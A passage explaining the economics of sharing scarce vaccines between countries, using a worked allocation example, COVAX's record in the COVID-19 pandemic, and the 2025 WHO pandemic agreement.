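The same conflict arises between governments, because each mainly counts illness among its own people. Eradication follows the weakest-link rule, since a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Success brings a large benefit because everyone can then stop vaccinating, as happened with smallpox, which the World Health Assembly declared eradicated in 1980. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in the last places with the disease, although each would prefer that another paid.

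Sharing a scarce vaccine is harder, because each dose sent abroad leaves one fewer at home. Suppose two countries each have two million older people, with a 1 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic, and eight million younger people, with a 0.05 per cent chance. There is enough vaccine for four million people. It prevents death completely and, for simplicity, has no effect on transmission.

| Allocation | Deaths in Country A | Deaths in Country B | Total |
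|---|---|---|---|
| Country A keeps every dose | 3,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| Older people in both countries get the vaccine | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A central allocator would choose the second plan. Country A's government would have to accept 1,000 more deaths at home to prevent 20,000 abroad, and its voters may not forgive it. Both countries would gain from promising to share before anyone knew which of them would have the vaccine. If each had an even chance of having it, each would expect 13,500 deaths at home without the promise and 4,000 with it. But the country that ended up with the vaccine would have a strong reason to break the promise, and a country that already has the factories may see no reason to make one.

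During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments behaved much like Country A. COVAX, an international scheme to buy and share vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had made their own deals with manufacturers, and India restricted exports from COVAX's largest supplier when cases surged at home. COVAX could allocate its own doses but had no power to make governments give up theirs. Ntais and Talias note that unequal power and control of manufacturing affect such bargains, and that promises to cooperate are credible only with monitoring, transparency and a sense of fairness.

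A central allocator can also use the wrong rule. COVAX planned to supply countries in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20 per cent of its people. Suppose Country A has three million older people and Country B has one million, with the same risks and the same four million doses as before. Vaccinating all the older people leaves 8,000 deaths. Giving each country two million doses leaves 17,500, because a million older people in Country A go without while younger people in Country B are vaccinated. The total is the same if Country A keeps every dose. Equal shares may still be easier for governments to accept, since governments do not have to agree on whose risk is greatest.

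In May 2025, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement intended to settle some of this in advance. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccine output available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement could not open for signature until governments had agreed the details in an annex. It gives the WHO no power to direct national policy, so a government could still keep its vaccine in an emergency.
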